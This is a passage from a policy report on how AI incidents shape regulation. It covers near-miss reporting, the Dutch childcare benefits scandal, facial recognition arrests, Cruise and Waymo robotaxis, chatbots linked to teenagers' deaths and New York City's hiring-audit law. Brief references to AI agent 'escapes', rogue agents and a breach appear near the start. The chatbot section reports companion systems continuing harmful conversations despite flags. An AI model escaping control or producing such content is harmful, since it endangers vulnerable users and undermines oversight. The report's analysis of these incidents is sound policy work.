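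The recommendation on independent investigations may be the hardest to carry out. According to GovAI, OpenAI's voluntary inquiry into the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons, but its limited scope left important questions open. The EU does not require an outside investigation. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies do not use established cybersecurity firms. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is independent of both the airlines and their regulator. AI has no equivalent body, and an investigator would need expertise that is scarce outside the AI companies.

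### The case for reporting near misses

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Washington and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A report that reached every airline might have saved them. AI companies that discover a fault in a design that other companies also use are in a similar position to United.

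The United States set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes the names before passing on what it learns. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes when they feel safe doing so.

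Near misses also provide more data than disasters. A rate estimated from four serious incidents has a margin of error of about 98%, compared with about 20% for one estimated from 100 near misses. Regulators could use the reports to find new kinds of failure and to judge whether a safeguard is working, two of the uses that Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes. But a fall in reported near misses would not prove that disasters had become less likely, because the two may have different causes and companies may have stopped reporting.

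Experience with medical devices suggests that reporting gaps can be large. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The more serious the problem, the less likely anyone was to report it. Manufacturers had a legal duty to report problems, but hospitals did not, and manufacturers could not report problems they had not heard about. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990.

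AI developers might report incidents better than device makers did, because there are few of them and many keep detailed logs of their own models. But when a customer runs the model inside its own product, the developer may know as little about what happens there as a device maker knew about what happened in a hospital. Mandatory reporting by developers therefore works best alongside other channels. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting systems in other sectors and similarly proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports.

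### Liability, secrecy and burden

Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission has tried to ease companies' fear of lawsuits by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That statement is weaker than protection from liability, because a plaintiff may still be able to use the facts in the report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours that would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system.

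A safe harbour that only stops lawyers from using the report itself still lets a victim sue using other evidence, but one that protects the company from liability for the incident takes away the victim's remedy and weakens the company's incentive to prevent the harm. The aviation system reduces this problem by excluding accidents and crimes, and an AI version could similarly limit its protection to near misses.

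Employees also need protection, since they may be the only people who can reveal what a company has left out. SB 53 forbids retaliation against only some employees who report serious dangers. The San Francisco Public Press found that the final amendments excluded contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Their exclusion matters more because the state has no regular way to check compliance. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

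Confidentiality can encourage reporting, but it also limits what others learn. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary for the legislature as due on 1 January 2027. The summary will contain only anonymised totals, which may be very small because the reporting threshold is so high. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes individual crash reports, and outside researchers have used such records to test Waymo's safety claims.

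The FDA's experience shows how secrecy can undermine incident reporting. For about two decades it let some device makers file summaries of familiar problems in a database that the public could not search. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that in 2016 the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Companies had reported the malfunctions to the regulator, but surgeons could not see the scale of the problem in the public database. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the records. Some details of an AI incident need to stay secret, especially those that would help someone repeat an attack. A regulator can usually withhold these and still publish the kind of failure, its consequences and the remedy.

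Broader reporting would create more work for companies and officials. If there really were a thousand escapes in a summer, and each report took a reviewer one day, four people would need a year to read them. Reviewers might miss important cases among the trivial ones. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's approach on the grounds that it bases rules on demonstrated risks and leaves companies room to experiment. The Hugging Face breach weakens this argument, because the law did not cover a risk that had already materialised. But the potential volume of reports is a good reason to require only a short, standard form for most near misses, and to reserve full investigations for the few that could have caused serious harm.

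More reports and better protection for those who file them would not ensure that victims find out. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance recommends coordination with affected parties but cannot compel it. SB 53 requires developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about an imminent danger to life, but does not generally require them to tell the people or companies affected. American states already require companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen. A similar duty for AI incidents would let a hacked company secure its systems, or a police force discard a false tip, without waiting for an investigation to finish or for the developer to publish anything about its model.

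## How reports of biased and faulty systems change the law

The few reported incidents that lead to a new law are often what political scientists call focusing events. Birkland's *After Disaster* uses the term for sudden calamities, such as earthquakes and oil spills, that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem. A focusing event is also uncommon, harms a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. A car crash can easily meet these conditions, but a computer model that wrongly denies benefits to one family at a time meets few of them until someone collects the cases.

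It takes more than attention to produce a law. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately, and that policy changes when the three come together. A disaster can open a "window" for such change, but the window soon closes, which favours people who already have a proposal. Birkland notes in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) that after an event some groups try to widen the issue and others try to contain it.

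At a panel in Dublin, Simon MacDougall, a privacy and AI strategist, said that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation" (Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*). He thought timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine also mattered.

Incidents give lawmakers information as well as pressure to act. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, argues that complex technologies have weaknesses nobody can identify in advance, and that investigators often find them only after something goes wrong. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the UK moved responsibility for offshore safety away from the department that also promoted oil production. It also began requiring each operator to make a safety case, an argument from evidence that its platform was safe. Aviation regulators set language standards for pilots and controllers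 after analysing seven accidents that killed 1,460 people.

Lupo compared AI incident databases with the EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act and found that they matched poorly. Autonomous vehicles made up almost 9% of incidents in one database but were missing from the draft's list of high-risk uses because the EU regulates vehicles under separate laws. Courts accounted for under 6% of government incidents in another database, yet the draft regulated judicial AI strictly. This suggests that lawmakers sometimes act on harms they foresee, before many people have been harmed.

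### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax office treated small mistakes in parents' childcare benefit paperwork as fraud. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and between 2004 and 2019 it made parents repay the full benefit, sometimes over minor errors. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple told to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. As they fell behind, their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two daughters went into care. Counts of children taken from affected families by the authorities range from over 1,600 to 3,104, but these counts can't show how many would otherwise have stayed at home.

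From 2013 the tax office used a model trained on past cases to help choose which parents to investigate. The model scored applications for their risk of error, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff showed a similar bias by treating dual nationality as a reason for suspicion (NL Times, 2020).

The harm took more than a decade to become a public scandal. Parents fought their cases one by one, and the courts mostly sided with the tax office. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. Journalists and two members of parliament then pressed for documents until a parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". The focusing event was this report on old harms, which took the work of an ombudsman, journalists and parliament to produce.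 The government resigned a month later.

The Dutch tax office's own records showed that it used nationality, so nobody had to compare error rates between nationalities to establish bias. The country's data protection authority found this use unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021. In 2022 it fined the office another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

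A 2020 law then let the tax office soften repayments that caused hardship, and the state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. The government also opened a public register of its algorithms, and the data protection authority set up a unit to coordinate their supervision. The EU's AI Act treats systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits as high-risk, but the EU has postponed its rules for such systems.

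The hardship law addresses the main cause better than the register does. A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed flawed laws that did not distinguish fraud from mistakes, a government looking for savings, and administrative courts that knew of the results and ignored them. The model influenced which parents the office checked, but the law determined what a mistake would cost them, so an unbiased model would have spread the harm more evenly without preventing it.

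The inquiry also found that the use of data to fight fraud had violated rights to privacy and equal treatment, and that officials had disregarded existing safeguards. It recommended, among other things, that courts test laws against the constitution, that the data protection authority get a bigger budget and that parliament abolish the benefits system. It warned that the underlying patterns persisted and that "it could happen again tomorrow". Redress has been slow. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help with children in care, and the children were back home in only 23 cases.

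### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Software had matched a poor-quality image from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photo. Police showed that photo in a line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody. Williams found out about the software because a detective mentioned the computer while questioning him, and the case became public five months after his arrest. Someone whom police investigate after a false match but never question may not find out that software was involved.

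In December 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US standards institute NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, which tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photos. In tests of whether two photos showed the same person, many of the algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training photos were part of the cause.

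When police use face recognition, they usually compare one photo with a whole database. In these searches, many algorithms produced the most false matches for African American women, though a few of the most accurate showed no detectable difference between groups.

Database searches make small differences matter more. Suppose the software falsely matches two members of a group once in every 10 million comparisons, and the database holds 100,000 people from that group. If the culprit is not in the database, the chance of at least one false match is:

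1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)¹⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

For a group with ten times the error rate and equally many photos in the database, the chance is about 9.5%.

The problem persists in later tests. NIST continues to publish error rates by sex, age and region of birth, and many algorithms still falsely match women born in West Africa much more often than men born in Eastern Europe. In December 2025, the British government released the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software that police use to search their national database. At one of the lower match thresholds, searches produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The figure was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The gap is too large to be chance, but the exact ratios are unreliable because false matches for white people were so rare.

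A stricter setting reduces the gap but gives the police fewer leads. According to the Guardian, British police chiefs ordered a stricter setting, which cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. They reversed the order after forces complained.

These figures do not prove that biased software caused the racial disparity in wrongful arrests. Most Americans known to have been wrongly arrested after a match are Black, but police databases also contain a disproportionate number of Black people. Some police departments also set the software to return a fixed number of lookalikes, even if the resemblance is weak. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on that list is innocent, regardless of the algorithm's error rates.

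American limits on police use of facial recognition have come mostly from cities, states and lawsuits. Maine banned most government uses in 2021. Virginia's 2022 law requires software that has scored at least 98% for "true positives" in a NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. But a true positive rate measures how often the software finds the right person when that person is in the database. An algorithm could pass the 98% test and still produce many false positives, the kind of error made in Williams's case.

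Maryland's 2024 law forbids police to arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition match. That better addresses the cause of Williams's wrongful arrest, but the Detroit police technically had more than a match, because the contractor had picked Williams from the line-up. The line-up was poor evidence because the software had chosen his photo for its resemblance to the thief, so a witness could easily make the same mistake. Maryland requires the supporting evidence to be independent, which should exclude such a line-up if courts read "independent" strictly.

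To settle Williams's lawsuit in June 2024, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would not put someone in a line-up based on a facial recognition match alone. The city also agreed to review its past cases involving the software. The agreement addresses what went wrong more directly than the state laws do, but it binds only one police department. In 2023, before the settlement, Detroit police also wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a match and a similar line-up.

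### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could act much faster because companies need its permission to run driverless cars. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after one of the company's cars dragged a woman in San Francisco. The car had stopped but then tried to pull over because its sensors had not detected that she was underneath, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

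Regulators might have taken longer to discover the dragging if only one agency had been involved. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the video that Cruise showed state officials at a meeting the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped. The officials learned of the dragging from another government agency and then asked Cruise for the full recording, which they received ten days after the meeting. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in addition to its civil penalty.

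California's DMV could suspend Cruise without a new law. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites existing regulations that let the department suspend a permit if cars were unsafe or a company had misrepresented safety information. The regulations did not mention a car that moves with someone underneath it, but their general standard of "unreasonable risk" covered this failure, which their drafters had probably not imagined.

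The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains, however, that the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions in August 2023, the DMV instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. The DMV also learned of cars stuck in traffic only from news reports and social media.

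Legislators responded in 2024 with AB 1777. In a press release carried by Publicnow (2024), its author's office called the law "a direct response" to events in San Francisco, including the one in which a Cruise car dragged a woman. Most of its provisions help emergency crews, who can order a fleet out of an area, speak to the company through the car and have a car moved. These provisions are well suited to preventing cars from blocking fire engines, but they would not have helped the woman who was dragged.

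The law was also weakened before it passed. Mission Local reports that an early version would have required police to issue traffic citations to a driverless car's manufacturer. An amendment replaced the citations with notices of "noncompliance" sent to the DMV, after the bill's author consulted the highway patrol and the body that runs the state's courts.

The California DMV's own rules, adopted in April 2026, go further. The department may now restrict the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must submit a safety case and report mileage, system failures and cars that get stuck.

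A month later, Waymo halted freeway rides because its cars had been entering closed construction zones. One passenger, quoted by SFist (2026), wrote that a Waymo had "blasted through cones" at highway speed with the police in pursuit. After 13 such incidents in and around Phoenix and San Francisco, the company recalled about 4,000 cars to fix the problem, as Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports. It began resuming freeway service on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

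The fix failed on 5 November, when three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. A spokesman said the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in other states.

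The ban fits the evidence closely. Waymo's strong mileage record comes from city streets, so banning its cars only from freeways lets the best-supported part of the service continue. The ban also responds to near misses, before a car has hit a road worker. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* explains that to get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable.

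### Chatbots and teenagers' deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother found the conversations on his phone and sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after discussing suicide at length with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August.

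The families had unusually good evidence of what the systems had written. The Raines' complaint, for example, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. A transcript cannot show whether a child would have lived without the chatbot, and no court has decided this in either case. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several cases, including the one brought by Setzer's mother.

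California passed SB 243 before anyone had published a rate of harm. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. At the Dublin panel, Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute said that campaigners against social media harms had needed whistleblowers and internal studies to have enough evidence to support action. Private conversations with a chatbot are even harder to study. But Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said society has "very low tolerance for harm to children", and the bereaved parents who testified for SB 243 gave legislators a reason to act without waiting for such studies.

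SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Since January 2026 their operators have had to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI system if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- maintain and publish a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users at risk to crisis services;
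- remind users whom they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from those minors.

People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred a user to crisis services.

Some of these safeguards were already present in the cases that prompted the law. Character.AI displayed a notice that its characters' statements were made up. In its defence to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. His parents' complaint is mainly about what else ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The duty to prevent harmful content addresses that problem, but the law doesn't specify how companies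 should test for it.

Amendments also dropped requirements that would have produced much of the evidence SB 243 could have provided: independent audits and reports on how often chatbots themselves raised the subject of suicide. A count of hotline referrals cannot replace these, because it would rise if more users were in distress, if the software detected distress better, or if the software began referring users in harmless conversations.

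On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He thought it might amount to a ban on children's use of such products. Companies reacted to the lawsuits as well as to the law. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations, a step SB 243 did not require.

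### What made a rule come sooner

The delays in these cases differ by a factor of hundreds.

| Case | From harm to public knowledge | From public knowledge to a binding measure | Main evidence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | More than ten years | Three years, to the hardship law | The tax office's records and an ombudsman's report |
| Facial recognition in Detroit | Five months | Four years, to the settlement | Error rates by group and police records |
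| Cruise | Three weeks, for the dragging | None, as the DMV disclosed it when suspending the permits | Video from the car |
| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | Days | Less than a week | Repeated incidents and a failed fix |
| Companion chatbots | Eight months | One year, to SB 243 | Transcripts |

A regulator with existing powers made the greatest difference. The DMV could withdraw permission without proving a crime or needing a new law, and Cruise and Waymo had to satisfy it before they could resume. In Detroit and the Netherlands, the organisation using the faulty system was part of the government, and the victims had to find another public body willing to restrain it.

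Identifiable victims mattered in every case, mostly because they attracted attention. Setzer's mother and Robert Williams became well known and campaigned for new laws. The Dutch parents were identifiable from the start, but the state had labelled them fraudsters, which made officials and journalists slower to sympathise.

Measured error rates did less to speed up rules than one might hope. Facial recognition had the best measurements of the four, yet the legal response has been slow and patchy, while SB 243 passed without a published error rate. Measurement had more influence on what the rules contained, as Virginia's testing requirement shows, although that requirement used the wrong measurement.

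All four cases led to some kind of rule, so they can't show how often similar harms lead to none. A fairer test would also include cases that drew little lasting attention. Credit applicants whom a model rejects because of their postcode have no video, transcript or permit authority to rely on, and usually don't know that they have a case. Even a widely reported event can leave the law unchanged. The Hugging Face breach, in which nobody was hurt, had not changed California law by November 2026.

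According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Kingdon similarly found that crises influenced transport policy more than health policy, partly because a transport disaster concentrates its harm in one place. By the same logic, a legislature that waits for a crisis will regulate robotaxis before credit models, even if the credit models do more damage.

### Guarding against the last failure

One objection to making law this way is that it protects people from the most recent scandal and neglects harms that nobody has seen yet. Thomas Birkland's research on disasters supports this objection. He found that the national focus on homeland security after the September 2001 attacks reduced attention to natural hazards and eroded the government's ability to manage disasters, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*. The effects became clear during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

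The Dutch scandal is a more troubling example because an earlier scandal helped to cause it. In 2013, television journalists revealed that criminal gangs had used Bulgarian citizens to claim Dutch benefits fraudulently. Politicians demanded action, and the tax office set up an anti-fraud team whose investigations later ruined many innocent parents, a harm that few people noticed for years. The Dutch House of Representatives concluded that journalists and its own members had played "a driving role" in the move to tough fraud policy.

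A response may not even fix the problem that prompted it. In May, Waymo recalled its cars for entering construction zones, and in November they were entering them again.

Company logs and pilots such as Utah's provide evidence from real use, so defenders of learning from incidents go a little too far when they reply that only incidents do. Still, incidents can expose problems that earlier tests and designers missed. NIST had measured the bias in facial recognition before Williams's arrest, but it tested algorithms, not police officers, and it took the arrest to show that detectives would treat a lookalike as a suspect and build a line-up around him. Likewise, the engineers who programmed Cruise's car to pull over after a collision had not foreseen that someone might be trapped beneath it.

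The objection is therefore strongest against narrow rules. A reminder every three hours that a chatbot isn't human addresses one feature of a few tragic cases, and would do nothing for a user who knows it is software and depends on it anyway. The objection is weaker against California's permit rules, under which the DMV can act on general grounds and receives reports of stuck cars and system failures. Those reports may reveal a problem that nobody had in mind when the DMV wrote the rules, and the department could then restrict the cars without waiting for a new law.

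When a regulator has broad powers, companies cannot be sure in advance what it will consider an unreasonable risk, and under public pressure it may overreact to a dramatic video. The DMV limited that danger in November by restricting only freeways and inviting Waymo to show that it had fixed the problem. Such powers also depend on staff who can judge the company's evidence. In June 2026 the DMV would have had a recall, a software fix and Waymo's assurances as evidence, and the cars returned to the freeways before anyone had shown that the fix worked.

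## Do bias audits and human oversight work?

California told Waymo to show that its cars could handle construction zones before returning them to freeways. Laws on decision systems, such as hiring software, seldom require such proof. They usually require a bias audit, a human reviewer, an impact assessment or an explanation, which lawmakers assume will prevent harm. Researchers have shown that some of these safeguards fail in particular settings and that others help under identifiable conditions. Some have never been properly tested.

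### The impact ratio

A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups, so that its owner, a regulator or the public can act on any disparity. In hiring, auditors usually calculate an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is only a rule of thumb, so a ratio of 0.6 is a reason to investigate, and 0.85 doesn't prove that a tool is fair.

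When a tool scores job applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them, auditors in New York City compare the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object that such measures do not reflect how employers use the tools, since each employer can set its own cut-off.

The choice of cut-off can change the ratio substantially. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, but one group's average is lower by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other will score above the overall median, a comfortable ratio of 0.85. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it will interview about 6% of the first group and 4% of the second, and the ratio falls to 0.66.

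### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and sex bias. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

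Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might be breaking others. Publishing the audits is supposed to prevent harm by letting applicants avoid employers with bad results, which gives employers a reason to choose fairer tools.

Bias audits can help applicants only if applicants can find them. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about retail or warehouse work.

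An employer with no posted audit might have no tool that the law covers, or might have one and be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", so the study can't show that 95% of these employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so two companies can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

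Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination, whereas the researchers estimate that the fines for not publishing an audit are at most $547,500 a year. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would violate the four-fifths rule. The students' findings fit the auditors' account, since only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the audits they found were below 0.8.

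Local Law 144, then, has failed to inform job seekers. No one has tested whether it has reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues argue that the law's design makes it impossible for researchers to find out.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, which looked worse than the earlier study's results. Much of the difference may come from the method of counting, because an audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Small groups will also produce some low ratios by chance.

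A larger problem is that 83% of the audits lacked data on race or sex for some applicants and left those applicants out of the calculations. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and their ratio 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it advanced, the ratio would be 1.2, and men would be the disadvantaged group.

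Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for the real audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unrealistic because it assumes each time that all the applicants with missing data belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still high enough to make a reassuring audit hard to rely on.

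Some audits showed little about the employer's own hiring, or even about the tool. The law lets employers pool data with other companies that use the same software, so an audit may include few or none of an employer's own applicants. It also permits "test data" when there are too few real applicants. About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and in at least one of them the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random. On average, random scores don't differ between groups, even if the real tool's scores do.

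### Enforcement and the position in 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, judged this system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also found only one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

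The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is weak reassurance, because the department waits for complaints and its hotline sends most of them elsewhere. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix how it handles complaints and to review audits more carefully, but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about or to investigate all of the 17. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

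The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money, more staff and a data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. This forecast of tougher enforcement doesn't show that the department has begun to enforce Local Law 144 effectively. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

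In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, that its guidelines on unequal outcomes are unconstitutional. The opinion covers the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

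Employers can still be liable for unequal outcomes because the opinion lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. Local Law 144 is also unaffected, since it requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no threshold. The change could lead more employers to publish bad results if they fear federal investigators less, but it could equally give them less reason to fix the problems that audits reveal.

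### An audit that companies acted on

The best evidence that audits can help comes from facial analysis software. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three companies' products, which guessed a person's sex from a photo and did worst on darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group.

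The comparison is suggestive, though nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2018. The conditions differed from New York's in ways that probably matter. Outsiders chose the products and photos, named the companies in the published results, and could repeat the same test. Local Law 144 lets the employer hire the auditor and decide whether the law applies, and it places no duties on the vendor, which could change the software. The companies that improved also did so on a known set of photos, which is easier than making a product fair everywhere.

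### Why passing one audit can mean failing another

Even a complete and honest audit has to use a definition of fairness, and several reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each apply for a job. In group A, 500 could do it well, and in group B, 300 could, perhaps because fewer of them had access to training. These shares, 50% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. An employer is choosing among three tools that each select 80% of the suitable applicants in both groups.

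| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio for B | Unsuitable applicants selected | Selected applicants who are suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 500 | 380 | 0.76 | A 20%, B 20% | A 80%, B 63% |
| Tool 2 | 500 | 300 | 0.60 | A 20%, B 9% | A 80%, B 80% |
| Tool 3 | 500 | 500 | 1.00 | A 20%, B 37% | A 80%, B 48% |

Tool 1 makes errors at the same rate in both groups but fails the four-fifths rule. Applicants selected by tool 2 are equally likely to be suitable whichever group they belong to, yet its impact ratio is worse than tool 1's. Tool 3 has a perfect impact ratio because it selects many more unsuitable people from group B.

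Better engineering would not remove the conflict. Let b be a group's base rate, s the share of its suitable applicants whom the tool selects, and r the share of those selected who are suitable. The share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool selects must then be:

b/(1 − b) × (1 − r)/r × s

Alexandra Chouldechova drew attention to this relationship in 2017. If r and s are the same for two groups but b differs, the result must also differ, unless the tool never selects an unsuitable applicant. Even a perfect tool would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.6.

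The disparity may still be unacceptable, because employers often measure suitability by managers' ratings, and if the managers are biased, the base rates will be too. Lawmakers therefore need to decide which error matters most in each use. In a check for benefit fraud, the worst mistake is usually to accuse an innocent family, so an audit should compare how often that happens in each group, which an impact ratio does not measure.

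### What oversight rules ask of people

A human overseer is supposed to catch a bad decision before it takes effect, whereas auditors look for patterns across many decisions. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems require human oversight partly for this reason.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people cannot do what these policies require. An overseer has to recognise when the system is wrong, usually without knowing the right answer, and leave it alone when it is right. In experiments, people often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice.

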